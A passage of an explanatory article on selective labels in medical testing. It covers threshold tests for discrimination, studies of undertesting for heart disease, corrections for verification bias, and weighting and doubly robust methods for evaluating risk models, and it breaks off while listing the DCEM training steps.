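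Comparing testing rates as well as yields can help. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) prove that, under certain assumptions, a group with both a lower testing rate and a higher yield faces a higher bar for testing. The main assumption is that the proportion of patients who belong to the group either only rises or only falls as risk increases. In the COVID-19 example, clinicians test half of each group, so a researcher using the combined method would correctly draw no conclusion from the higher yield alone.

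The assumption can fail when it is easier to tell sick and healthy people apart in one group than in the other. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) show this with a hypothetical example of police searches. Officers search 71% of drivers in the first group and find contraband in 39% of those searches. In the second group, they search 64% and find contraband in 44%. These rates would arise if officers searched drivers whose chance of carrying contraband was above 30% in the first group and 35% in the second. They fit thresholds of 30% and 25% equally well if risk varies more widely in the second group. The second group could therefore face the lower threshold, even though its lower search rate and higher yield both suggest a higher one.

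Gaebler and Goel found that their assumption held approximately in data on lending, law school applicants, bail and police searches. They didn't test it on medical decisions. The assumption might fail for heart attacks if clinicians expect symptoms typical of men and so find it harder to tell which women are sick.

### Estimating the bar itself

Simoiu and colleagues proposed the threshold test, which estimates the bar and the distribution of risk in each group at the same time. In medical terms, a clinician sees a patient's risk p and orders a test if p exceeds a bar t. For each group in each location,

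testing rate = P(p > t)

yield = average of p among patients with p > t.

The distribution of p reflects everything that clinicians use to judge risk, including information that was never recorded. Researchers therefore don't need to know what clinicians saw in each patient, but they must make assumptions about how risk is distributed across patients.

Each group in each location has three unknowns (its average risk, how widely risk varies, and the bar) but only two observed rates, which are too few to determine them. Simoiu and colleagues assume that average risk depends on one effect for the group and another for the location, which combine in the same way everywhere, and they make a similar assumption about how widely risk varies. The bars can still vary freely between groups and locations. With four groups and 100 locations, these assumptions reduce the unknowns from 1,200 to 606, fewer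 than the 800 observed rates.

Simoiu and colleagues applied the threshold test to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. In Raleigh, 16% of searches of Black drivers found contraband, compared with 13% for White drivers. The test estimated that officers searched Black drivers at a lower likelihood of finding contraband, 6% compared with 9% for White drivers, although the yields alone suggest that officers required stronger evidence to search Black drivers. As a check, the researchers replaced race with the season or the day of the week and found little difference in the estimated thresholds, as expected.

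The original method could take hours to run. Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, reduced this to minutes by using a mathematically simpler family of distributions to describe risk. In medical terms, the signals from sick and healthy patients follow two normal curves of equal width, and a clinician infers a patient's risk from the signal. The share of patients who are sick and the distance between the curves together determine the distribution of risk.

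Threshold tests rely on assumptions, even when they can be computed quickly. Gaebler and Goel object that the tests' estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone don't determine them. A model can therefore fit the observed rates closely and still estimate the wrong thresholds.

### COVID-19 tests in Indiana

Pierson adapted the threshold test to COVID-19, using test and case counts by race and county in Indiana up to 16 August 2020. The policing version starts with people officers have already stopped, while the COVID-19 version includes the whole population of each county and allows for more than one test per person.

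The estimated bar for testing was an infection risk of about 10% for Hispanic residents, 4% for non-Hispanic Black residents and 3% for non-Hispanic White residents. Before rounding, the bar for Hispanic residents was 3.6 times that for White residents, and the bar for Black residents was 1.4 times that for White residents. The model also estimated higher infection risks among Black and Hispanic residents, but the higher risks didn't fully explain these groups' higher yields.

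The data lacked ethnicity for about half of tests and cases in the median county, and race for 10–20%. Indiana also reported race and ethnicity separately, so Pierson had to assume that the same proportion of Black and White residents were Hispanic. The gap had the same direction under other ways of handling the data, but its size varied, with ratios of 3.6 to 4.4 for Hispanic residents and 1.4 to 1.8 for Black residents.

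These bars also reflect more than clinicians' decisions. Whether someone got a test could depend on whether they sought one, could reach a testing site or had to take repeated tests for work. If White residents took more routine tests without symptoms, for example, their estimated bar would be lower even if clinicians treated everyone alike. The results may show unequal access to testing but not where it arose.

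### Following untested patients

Some untested patients later become ill in ways that suggest a missed diagnosis. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used such events to look for undertesting of high-risk patients, regardless of group. They studied 246,265 emergency visits by 129,859 patients to a large hospital between January 2010 and May 2015. Doctors tested for a blocked coronary artery after 2.9% of visits, using a stress test or cardiac catheterization. They counted a test as positive if the patient received a stent or bypass surgery within ten days, which happened after 14.6% of tests.

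They trained a model on most of the patients and evaluated it on the rest. The table divides tested patients into five equal groups by predicted risk. The testing rates are for all patients in those risk ranges, tested or not.

| Predicted risk | Test yield | Share of patients tested | Estimated cost of testing per year of life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.1% | 1.2% | $1,352,000 |
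| Second fifth | 3.6% | 1.7% | $319,000 |
| Middle fifth | 7.0% | 4.7% | $192,000 |
| Fourth fifth | 16.8% | 8.8% | $114,000 |
| Highest fifth | 42.9% | 38.3% | $46,000 |

Doctors tested some patients who were very unlikely to benefit, but left untested more than 60% of the patients a model predicted were at highest risk. This doesn't prove that the untested patients needed a test, because doctors may have had good reasons to think their risk was lower than the model predicted.

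Mullainathan and Obermeyer found strong evidence that doctors knew more than the model. Taken literally, the model's predictions implied that testing the high-risk untested patients would produce 2,738 more positive results, about ten times as many as doctors had found in the evaluation data. Adding electrocardiograms, which doctors could see but the original model could not, lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of patients who had one and for all of the untested patients previously rated highest.

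They therefore counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and diagnoses of heart damage confirmed by a troponin test among untested patients over the next 30 days. Their benchmark was an event rate of 2%, above which common clinical guidelines recommend considering a test. In the two highest tenths of predicted risk, 8.3% of untested patients had an event. These patients made up only 0.9% of everyone untested. If doctors had correctly judged them to be safe, their event rate should have been low.

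### What if doctors had other reasons not to test?

Some of these patients may have been too frail for an invasive procedure. Mullainathan and Obermeyer excluded patients aged 80 or over and those in poor health, but records do not always show frailty. They separately checked high-risk patients who had no electrocardiogram, whose doctors probably suspected no heart problem. The event rate was 4.3% in this group and 6.6% among high-risk patients who had no troponin test.

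These rates are above the 2% benchmark, but the estimate for patients without an electrocardiogram is imprecise. In the appendix to *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) report an event rate of 4.2% in the highest-risk fifth of these patients, with a standard error of 1.9 points, so the true rate could be below 2%. The evidence that doctors overlooked these patients is therefore weaker than the evidence that high-risk untested patients as a whole had many events.

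### Do patients benefit when doctors test more?

Mullainathan and Obermeyer also used a natural experiment. The staff who first assess patients change from shift to shift, and some shifts lead to more testing than others. If similar patients arrive on each shift, comparing their later health can show whether more testing helps. They measured the testing rate among everyone else on each patient's shift and accounted for the hour, the day of the week and the time of year. Age, sex, race, income and risk factors for heart disease were similar across shifts.

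On average, more testing had no clear effect on health. But in the highest-risk fifth of patients, mortality over the following year was about 2.5 percentage points (roughly a third) lower among those seen on the highest-testing shifts than among those seen on the lowest-testing ones.

This result addresses the concern about frailty more directly, because it measures whether testing more high-risk patients improves their health. It assumes that shifts affect long-term health only through testing for blocked arteries. That assumption would fail if staff who order more tests also notice other problems or provide better care, as they might. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that such differences would probably have helped lower-risk patients too. But their model estimates slightly higher mortality for the lowest-risk patients on high-testing shifts. Possible explanations include harm from unnecessary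 tests, unmeasured differences between patients, and the model's assumption that the effect changes in a straight line with risk.

The size of the benefit is also hard to interpret. By one measure in the paper, doctors tested 32.3% of the highest-risk patients on high-testing shifts and 5.8% on low-testing ones. A 2.5-point fall in mortality would then mean that about one in ten extra tests prevented a death. In another of the paper's comparisons, testing rose only from 16.8% to 19.9%, which would imply, implausibly, that most extra tests prevented a death. The result is therefore better evidence that some high-risk patients benefit from testing than of how many lives more testing would save.

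Estimates of how many patients doctors should have tested also vary widely. Testing the highest-risk fifth of patients at the rate of the hospital's highest-testing shifts would add 15.6% to the current number of tests. Doing the same at every level of risk where testing appeared cost-effective would add 99.5%. The larger figure assumes that tests would be as valuable for untested patients as for tested ones with the same predicted risk, but the electrocardiogram results make this doubtful.

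Mullainathan and Obermeyer found a similar pattern in 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients across the United States. They estimated that the number of high-risk patients doctors failed to test was at least 17.9% of the number they tested. The insurance records contained no electrocardiograms or laboratory results, so the researchers couldn't repeat their checks for frailty or confirm diagnoses of heart damage.

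### Is the undertesting concentrated in particular groups?

Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared testing rates between groups at the same predicted risk. Doctors tested Hispanic patients 0.4 percentage points less often than White patients, which is substantial given an overall testing rate of 2.9%. They tested Black patients 0.3 points less often than White patients, but this difference wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level. They tested women 0.8 points more often than men.

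These comparisons use far more information than matching on age, sex, complaint and triage score, but patients at equal predicted risk may still differ in true risk. At the same predicted risk, the test yield was 1.3 points lower for Hispanic patients than for White patients, with a standard error of 2.4 points. This estimate is too imprecise to show whether Hispanic patients faced a higher, lower or equal threshold for testing.

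### What each comparison reveals about equal need

These methods can disagree in the earlier example of groups A and B, which have identical records and the same true disease risk of 10%. Clinicians test fewer patients in B, either because they apply a higher threshold for testing or because they overlook the unrecorded sign of disease.

| | Group A | Group B, higher bar | Group B, sign overlooked |
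|---|---|---|---|
| Testing rate | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Test yield | 14% | 20% | 10% |
| Disease among untested patients | 6% | 7.5% | 10% |
| Cases missed, out of 100 | 30 | 60 | 80 |

Comparing testing rates among patients with the same record shows that B is undertested in both cases, but only because these patients have the same average risk in both groups. In a real hospital, a group could also be tested less because its risk is lower in ways the record doesn't capture.

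Test yields reveal the higher threshold for testing. But when clinicians overlook the sign, yields make it look as if they test B too readily, even though they miss the most cases. A threshold test wouldn't solve this problem even if it estimated the threshold perfectly, because the clinicians are misjudging risk.

Following untested patients comes closest to measuring missed disease, and in both cases it would show that group B has more of it. But it works only if missed disease leads to events that researchers can observe equally well in both groups. The heart study, for example, recorded later diagnoses only for patients who returned to the same health system. If one group more often went elsewhere, its missed cases would be harder to find. One group could also have a higher event rate because its patients are frailer, even if testing doesn't differ between the groups.

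Even with complete follow-up, detecting small differences requires large samples. If one in five missed cases in the example led to an event, the event rates among untested patients would be 1.2% in A and 1.5% in B with the higher bar. Researchers would need about 23,000 untested patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

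## Why can accuracy measured on tested patients mislead?

Developers normally check a risk model by comparing its predictions with outcomes in new patients. Under selective labels, they can do this only for patients whom clinicians tested, and accuracy measured in those patients can differ greatly from accuracy in everyone on whom a hospital will use the model. Medical statisticians first described this problem for screening tests, where simple arithmetic shows the bias and the standard correction.

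### Verification bias and its correction

Suppose 1,000 patients take a screening test, and a definitive test can show who is sick. Doctors order the definitive test for most patients who screen positive but for few who screen negative.

| | Screen positive | Screen negative |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 200 | 800 |
| Verified patients | 180 | 80 |
| Verified patients with the disease | 90 | 4 |
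| Verified patients without it | 90 | 76 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients who screen positive, and specificity is the share of healthy patients who screen negative. Among verified patients, sensitivity is 90/94, or 96%, and specificity is 76/166, or 46%. Both figures are wrong for all 1,000 patients as a group because doctors verified 90% of those who screened positive but only 10% of the rest. The calculation therefore leaves out most of the sick patients the screening test missed and most of the healthy patients it correctly cleared. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same pattern in imaging, where sensitivity comes out too high and specificity too low when doctors verify only positive results.

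Begg and Greenes's correction applies the disease rate among verified patients with each screening result to everyone with that result. Half of the verified patients who screened positive have the disease, which implies 100 cases among all 200 patients who screened positive. The rate among verified patients who screened negative is 5%, which implies 40 cases among all 800 who screened negative. The corrected sensitivity is 100/140, or 71%, and the corrected specificity is 760/860, or 88%.

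The correction is valid if, among patients with the same screening result, doctors verify the sick and the healthy equally often. That is, verification results must be missing at random given the screening result. If doctors also consider age when deciding whom to verify, an analyst can apply the correction within age groups. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the correction to three screening tests at once, for a study of prostate cancer screening.

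Predictive values need no correction when verification depends only on the screening result, as Arifin and Yusof (2025) point out in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*. In the example, 50% of patients who screen positive are sick and 95% of those who screen negative are healthy, both among verified patients and in the corrected figures.

### How far can the correction be trusted?

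The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on the four cases among the 80 verified patients who screened negative, because each represents ten cases. A standard formula gives it a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 91%. The uncorrected figure of 96% has a much narrower interval, about 92% to 100%, which doesn't contain the corrected estimate.

The simulations in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* show that the correction becomes unreliable when a study finds few sick patients among those who screened negative. If none of the 80 tested patients who screened negative had been sick, the corrected sensitivity would have been 100%. But if 29 of all 800 patients who screened negative were sick, the true sensitivity would be only 78%, and a random sample of 80 would still miss all 29 about one time in 20.

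More data can't help if the assumption is wrong. Arifin and Yusof describe an extension by Zhou in which the analyst supplies the ratio between the verification rates of sick and healthy patients with the same screening result. This ratio also appears in the earlier formula for tested-only training. Suppose it is 1 for patients who screen positive. If doctors verify sick patients twice as often as healthy ones among those who screen negative, there are about 21 cases among the 800 and sensitivity is 83%. If they verify the sick patients half as often as the healthy ones, there are about 76 cases and sensitivity is 57%. Analysts rarely know the ratio, so they report results for a range of values.

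Arifin and Yusof also compare methods on real data from 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary disease. Only 471 of them went on to have angiography.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Verified patients only | 97.5% | 14.4% |
| Begg and Greenes's correction | 81.9% | 59.2% |
| Model in which verification can also depend on the disease itself | 71.2% | 64.4% |

Under both corrections, the scan misses far more disease than it appears to among verified patients, but the two estimates differ by more than ten points. For the model's figures in the last row to be right, about 74% of the patients with a positive scan who did not have angiography must have been sick, compared with 46% of those who did. That would be odd if doctors sent the sickest patients for angiography, though it could happen if they avoided sending the frailest. The scan and angiography results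 can't show which correction is closer to the truth.

### How selection changes AUC and calibration

A risk model gives probabilities rather than a positive or negative result, so selection can distort more measures of accuracy. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022), Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen describe three classes of label selection and simulate five scenarios with different causes. The AUC among patients with observed labels could be misleading when recorded features affected who had one, and calibration was misleading when the label itself affected selection.

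Suppose a perfectly calibrated model assigns each of four risks, 10%, 40%, 60% and 90%, to 1,000 patients. The patients at 40% and 60% are the hard cases, because their predicted risks leave more doubt about whether they are sick.

| Whom clinicians test | AUC among tested patients | Disease rate among tested patients with predicted risks of 10%, 40%, 60% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, or a random half | 0.825 | 10%, 40%, 60%, 90% |
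| 90% of hard cases, 10% of easy ones | 0.657 | 10%, 40%, 60%, 90% |
| 10% of hard cases, 90% of easy ones | 0.897 | 10%, 40%, 60%, 90% |
| 80% of the sick, 20% of the healthy | 0.825 | 31%, 73%, 86%, 97% |
| Sick patients: 90% of hard cases, 10% of easy ones; healthy patients: half those rates | 0.657 | 18%, 57%, 75%, 95% |

The model is the same in every row, but its AUC falls when clinicians test mostly hard cases, because the tested sample then contains few pairs that are easy to rank, such as a sick patient with a predicted risk of 90% and a healthy one with 10%. Calibration doesn't change because testing depends only on predicted risk, so tested and untested patients with the same predicted risk are equally likely to be sick.

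When testing depends only on whether a patient is sick, the AUC stays the same, because testing more of the sick doesn't change the mix of scores among the sick or among the healthy. But at every predicted risk, the odds of disease are four times as high among tested patients as in the whole population, so the model seems to underestimate risk. A developer who raised the predictions to match the tested patients would make a perfectly calibrated model wrong for the whole population. In the last row, both the AUC and calibration are wrong.

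Corbin and colleagues found that weighting recovers the true performance when the selection probabilities are correct. In the second and third rows, an analyst would count each patient of the rarely tested kind ten times and each of the others 1.11 times, which restores the AUC to 0.825. In the last two rows, the right weight depends on whether the patient is sick, and in the last row it also depends on the predicted risk. An analyst can get those probabilities from a simulation but not from a hospital's records alone.

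### When a model hides its own easy cases

Selection can also begin after a hospital starts using a model. In the same paper, Corbin and colleagues trained three models to flag laboratory tests with predictable results, so that clinicians could avoid ordering them. They then simulated what would happen if clinicians cancelled the flagged tests as intended.

When the model's predictions lead to cancelled tests, those tests produce no results. The remaining results come mostly from tests the model couldn't predict confidently, so it seems to get worse. In the simulations, the AUC calculated from these results was up to 20% below the true value. Corbin and colleagues warn that a gap this large could lead a hospital to switch off a successful tool.

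The four-level example shows the same effect if the predicted risk is the chance of an abnormal result and an alert appears at 10%. The model's measured AUC falls as clinicians follow more of the alerts, from 0.825 when every test is done to 0.798 when they cancel half of the flagged tests and 0.739 when they cancel all of them.

If clinicians cancel every flagged test, ordinary weighting can't help, because those tests have no results to weight. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) makes the same point about programmes that try to keep patients from returning to hospital, for example by phoning them after discharge. Hospitals often offer this help to everyone above a risk threshold, so there are no comparable patients who went without it.

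### Withholding some alerts at random

Corbin and colleagues propose that the software randomly withhold a small share of alerts, so that clinicians order those tests as they would without the model. Each result from a withheld alert gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability of withholding, which is 20 if the software withholds 5% of alerts. Results from tests that would never have triggered an alert keep a weight of 1. In the four-level example, the software would withhold about 50 of 1,000 alerts. About five of the results would be abnormal and 45 normal, and after weighting they would count as 100 abnormal and 900 normal results. The AUC returns to 0.825, apart from chance variation. In Corbin and colleagues' simulations, this procedure recovered the models' true performance.

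When a clinician overrides an alert and orders the test anyway, an analyst should treat the result as missing, even though the hospital has it. The clinician may have seen something worrying that wasn't available to the model, so these patients don't represent everyone with an alert. The patients whose alerts were withheld already include some whose clinicians would have overridden the alert, so adding the overridden results would count such patients too often.

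Discarding results and giving large weights to a few others makes the estimate less precise. Suppose a model issues 10,000 alerts in a year, and 2% of the flagged tests would have been abnormal. Withholding 5% of alerts would yield 500 tests and about ten abnormal results. The hospital would estimate that 200 of the 10,000 flagged tests would have been abnormal, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80 to 320. Withholding 10% would narrow the interval to about 120 to 280 but add another 500 tests that clinicians might otherwise have avoided.

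Withholding an alert that discourages testing usually means only that a patient gets a test the clinician was going to order anyway, but withholding an alert that warns of sepsis could delay treatment. The method also covers only tests that clinicians planned to order, so it can't show how the model would perform in patients whom nobody thought of testing.

A hospital could instead pause the whole programme. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* notes that this allows an unbiased evaluation, as does the control group of a randomised trial. But a pause deprives every patient of the programme, whereas random withholding affects only a few at a time.

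### What does a good score on tested patients show?

A good score on tested patients is good evidence that a model will perform well on future patients whom clinicians would test in the same way. That may be enough for a model that decides which angiograms a specialist should read first, since every patient it scores will have had angiography. It is not enough for a model meant to find patients whom clinicians overlook, because the score was measured on different patients. The electrocardiogram models discussed earlier ranked catheterized patients well but did worse than chance among untested ones, so Schubert and colleagues call for evaluating models in the population where a hospital intends to use them.

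Low accuracy among tested patients can also mislead, because clinicians may have tested mostly hard cases. Developers can check for this by comparing the model's predicted risks for tested and untested patients, which doesn't require knowing their outcomes. If tested patients cluster at middling risks while untested patients have very low or very high risks, the AUC among tested patients is probably lower than it would be among all patients. This comparison can't reveal whether clinicians chose whom to test using unrecorded information.

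A model's perfect score on patients with confirmed diagnoses may reveal little about its accuracy in patients whose disease status remains uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted ACR TI-RADS Assessment of Thyroid Nodules* evaluates a model that could spare patients a biopsy. The model rated all 48 cancers confirmed by surgery as high risk, a sensitivity of 100%. But surgeons had removed only 73 of the 1,009 nodules, and doctors had chosen those patients partly because their nodules looked suspicious. If the other 936 nodules included ten cancers that the model had rated low risk and none that it had rated high risk, its sensitivity would be 48 out of 58, or 83%. According to the study, its result doesn't establish that avoiding biopsies would be safe.

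Following patients who don't have the definitive test can recover some of the missing outcomes. In breast screening, researchers can search cancer registries for later diagnoses among women whose scans looked clear. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review of 13 studies, found that only seven had done so, while the other six counted only cancers that screening detected. It also reports that 11 studies included cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which is hard to reconcile with the count of seven. The review calls verification bias the main limitation of this research.

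Follow-up creates another problem if researchers use it for only some patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of scans for blood clots in the lungs in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Doctors performed angiography on 57 of them and relied on follow-up to rule out a clot in the other 74. A small clot that angiography would reveal may dissolve without causing symptoms, so the two methods don't measure quite the same thing.

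### Choosing whom to verify

If researchers choose which patients to verify, they don't have to guess why those patients were verified. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for algorithms that search health records for patients with a particular condition. Reviewers read the chart of every patient the algorithm flags and of a random sample of the rest. The calculation is almost the same as Begg and Greenes's, but its assumption about how patients are selected for verification holds by design.

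Researchers can also plan how precisely they will estimate sensitivity. If they reviewed all 200 patients who screened positive in the first example and 80 of the 800 who screened negative, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points by Tang and colleagues' formula. Reviewing 400 of those who screened negative would reduce it to about 6 points. If the missed cases are concentrated among patients with higher predicted risks, reviewers can gain precision by sampling more of those patients after a pilot round. In simulations, this helped when the predicted risks were informative but otherwise made little difference.

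Tang and colleagues applied the method to an algorithm that detects the return of breast cancer in 3,336 patients, with reviews of 125 to 175 charts from patients it had not flagged. They assume that a chart review always reveals the true outcome. This is reasonable for a cancer that doctors have diagnosed and recorded, but reviewers can't find a blocked artery in a chart if nobody looked for one. Sampling charts at random therefore doesn't correct for clinicians' choice of which patients to test, although it does correct for researchers' choice of which records to read.

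### What should a validation report say about testing?

Recent guidelines cover parts of this problem. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) gives reviewers 18 questions for judging the evaluation of a prediction model, including whether the choice of participants produced a representative dataset, whether researchers assessed outcomes similarly for everyone, and whether the analysis handled missing outcomes appropriately. Reviewers using QUADAS-3, a tool published in February 2026 for judging studies of diagnostic accuracy, define an ideal trial and draw a diagram of how patients moved through the actual study. They then judge the risk of bias separately for each accuracy estimate, according to the University of Bristol. Separate judgments suit selective labels because the same study can give a sound estimate of calibration and a misleading AUC.

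Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, say researchers should explain how they identified participants, how they handled missing results from the definitive test, and whether the data match the patients the model is intended for. No item on the STARD-AI checklist explicitly requires researchers to report testing rates by predicted risk, which would show readers how the tested patients were selected.

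A report on a model validated with selective labels would let readers judge the result if it gave:

- the number of patients eligible for the model and the share who had the definitive test, overall and in each group
- the testing rate at each level of predicted risk
- the reasons for testing, the methods used to verify disease, any exclusions and the length of follow-up, which *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends for studies of thyroid nodules
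- whether the analysis dropped untested patients, counted them as healthy or used weights, and how results change under other plausible assumptions
- whether clinicians could see the model's prediction when they decided whom to test.

Researchers can add evidence from clinicians who test at different rates, since those who test more readily reveal outcomes that others leave unknown.

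## What can be corrected when the records contain everything that drove testing?

Suppose a nurse in the earlier two-group example had recorded the alarming sign in the notes. Testing in the example depends only on group and the sign, so results would be missing at random given the records. Untested patients would be as sick as tested patients with the same record, so an analyst could use the tested patients' results to estimate how sick the untested patients were. Most corrections for selective labels assume that results are missing at random in this way. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that the assumption may fail when decisions draw on unrecorded "soft information", such as interviews or history.

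### Inverse probability weighting

Inverse probability weighting makes each tested patient stand in for similar patients whom clinicians didn't test. If clinicians test one in ten patients of some kind, each tested patient of that kind counts ten times. Write eᵢ for patient i's testing probability and n for the number of patients, tested or not. The estimated disease rate is

(1/n) × Σ TᵢYᵢ/eᵢ.

Untested patients add nothing to the sum because their T is 0, but they still count in n. The answer depends on what the analyst uses to calculate the testing probabilities.

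| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results with and without the sign | 54 and 16 | 36 and 4 |
| Testing probability, using group only | 50% | 20% |
| Weighted number of cases | 70/0.5 = 140 | 40/0.2 = 200 |
| Estimated disease rate | 14% | 20% |
| Testing probability with and without the sign | 90% and 40% | 60% and 10% |
| Weighted number of cases | 54/0.9 + 16/0.4 = 100 | 36/0.6 + 4/0.1 = 100 |
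| Estimated disease rate | 10% | 10% |

Weighting by group alone gives the same wrong answers as tested-only training. All tested patients in a group get the same weight, so patients with the sign are still overrepresented. When the weights also use the sign, tested patients without it count for more, and both estimates are correct. The estimate for B is less precise, because it depends on four positive results that count ten times each. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 14%, compared with 8% to 12% for A.

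To train a risk model this way, a developer multiplies each tested patient's contribution to the training error by 1/eᵢ. The weights can depend on the sign even if the model doesn't take it as an input. Weights that depend only on the model's inputs don't change what a flexible model learns. This is why weighting on the electrocardiogram alone didn't fix the reversed ranking in the simulation by Schubert and colleagues. Such weights can still help a model too simple to fit every kind of patient, because they make it more accurate for the kinds that clinicians seldom test.

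### Doubly robust estimation

An analyst could instead train a model on tested patients, using every recorded factor including the sign, and average its predictions over everyone. Weighting works if the testing probabilities are right, and this alternative works if the predicted risks are right. Doubly robust estimation combines them and needs only one of the two to be right. If m(Xᵢ) is the predicted risk, the estimate is

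(1/n) × Σ [m(Xᵢ) + (Tᵢ/eᵢ) × (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ))].

The first term in the brackets is the prediction. The second uses tested patients to measure how far the predictions are off, and weights those errors to represent everyone. In group B, where the true rate is 10%, it works as follows:

| Predicted risks | Testing probabilities | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (20% for everyone) | Right (60% with the sign, 10% without) | 20% | −10 points | 10% |
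| Right (30% with the sign, 5% without) | Wrong (20% for everyone) | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| Wrong (20% for everyone) | Wrong (20% for everyone) | 20% | 0 | 20% |

In the first row, tested patients with the sign include 12 more cases than predicted, which weighting raises to 20. Tested patients without it include 12 fewer cases than predicted, which weighting raises to 120. The net correction is 100 fewer cases per 1,000 patients.

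If nobody recorded the sign, both the predictions and the testing probabilities are wrong, as in the last row. Doubly robust estimation therefore protects against modelling the recorded factors badly, but not against missing ones. It also helps when the predictions and testing probabilities are both only slightly wrong, because their errors are multiplied together. If the testing probabilities are a tenth too high and the predicted risks are two percentage points too high, the estimate is off by only about 0.2 points.

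The quantity in brackets can also stand in for a patient's unknown disease status when a hospital evaluates a model. To estimate sensitivity, for example, an analyst sums it over the patients the model flags and divides by its sum over all patients. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) used this approach in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* on more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania. They wanted to predict whether someone would report a family again within six months if staff didn't investigate, an outcome the records show only for calls staff didn't investigate.

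Coston and colleagues compared a model trained on all calls with one trained only on uninvestigated calls. The two performed about equally well on uninvestigated calls. The second did better on the doubly robust estimate of performance across all calls, because the first underestimated risk for families whom an investigation had helped. The researchers couldn't check this estimate against true outcomes, so they tested how well each model predicted a related outcome, the later removal of a child from the home. The second model had an AUC of 0.62 and the first 0.48, slightly worse than chance, which gives only indirect support to the doubly robust result. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* notes more generally that weighting and imputation don't provide true outcomes for patients whose outcome nobody observed.

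Sometimes the records contain a factor that the final model can't use. For example, a researcher might extract the alarming sign from notes written after the visit, but a model that advises clinicians during the visit wouldn't have it. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) calls this "runtime confounding" and proposes a doubly robust way to train the model. In outline, an analyst calculates the bracketed quantity using every recorded factor, then trains the final model to predict it from the permitted inputs. This procedure often outperformed competing ones in experiments. *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) extends the idea to ranges of likely outcomes, and describes its assumptions as untestable. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) extends doubly robust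 evaluation to populations with no observed outcomes.

### Why rare testing makes these methods unstable

Both formulas divide by the testing probability, so a small probability produces a large weight. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with mild symptoms and a 5% risk, only two get the test, so each counts as 500 patients. The estimated disease rate is 0% if both results are negative (which happens 90% of the time), 50% if one is positive and 100% if both are. The estimates would average 5% across many such hospitals, but each hospital's estimate would be wrong.

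Analysts often raise very low testing probabilities to a minimum, such as 5%. In this example, that would reduce each weight from 500 to 20, leaving these patients with 4% of the influence they should have. The estimate becomes more stable, but it mostly describes the patients whom clinicians test more often.

Chang and Wiens compared these methods in simulations where clinicians followed sharp testing rules, which leave many patients with testing probabilities near 0 or 1. Across several simulated relationships between features and disease, inverse probability weighting had a median AUC of 0.829, slightly better than the 0.808 for unweighted training on tested patients only, but its AUC fell as low as 0.598. A doubly robust method had a median AUC of only 0.643. Chang and Wiens had trimmed its testing probabilities at 5%, which they suggest may have introduced bias.

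### Learning from positive and unlabelled cases

Some methods use only the positive results as labels and treat all other patients as unlabelled, a mixture of healthy people and undiagnosed cases. Bekker and Davis explain in their survey of this field that learning from such data requires assumptions about how positive cases get their labels, about the patients with and without the condition, or both.

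The simplest assumption is that clinicians find the same share of cases whatever the patient's features. Bekker and Davis (2018) relax this in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* by letting the share depend on some of the recorded features. They use expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating the missing values and refitting the model to those estimates. In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) report that accounting for selective labelling improved their models even when they didn't know how the selection worked.

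These methods suit records that list diagnoses but not negative tests. When negative results are available, treating them as unlabelled throws information away. In group B, 40 patients test positive, 160 test negative and 800 have no test. If r is the true risk and c is the share of cases that clinicians find, the probability that a patient without a positive result is sick is

r(1 − c)/(1 − rc) = (0.1 × 0.6)/(1 − 0.04) = 6.25%.

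A method that only separates patients into positive and unlabelled would assign this probability to all 960 remaining patients, even if it used the correct values of r and c. But none of the 160 who tested negative are sick, compared with 7.5% of the untested.

The negative results also help to distinguish a rare disease from one that clinicians rarely find, which positive labels alone can't do. The 160 negative tests show that 800 of B's patients never had a test. If testing depends only on what is in the records, B's 40 known cases therefore can't be its only ones.

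### Disparate Censorship Expectation-Maximization

Chang and Wiens designed Disparate Censorship Expectation-Maximization (DCEM) to use positive results, negative results and untested patients together. It makes these causal assumptions:

- The recorded features influence disease. Group may be associated with those features but has no further effect on disease.
- The recorded features and group influence testing, and no unrecorded information influences both testing and disease.
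- Tests are accurate, and untested patients are labelled negative.

Group therefore helps to predict who gets tested, but it isn't an input to the risk model. Training has four steps:

1. **Pre-training.** Fit a risk model to tested patients only, as in tested-only training.
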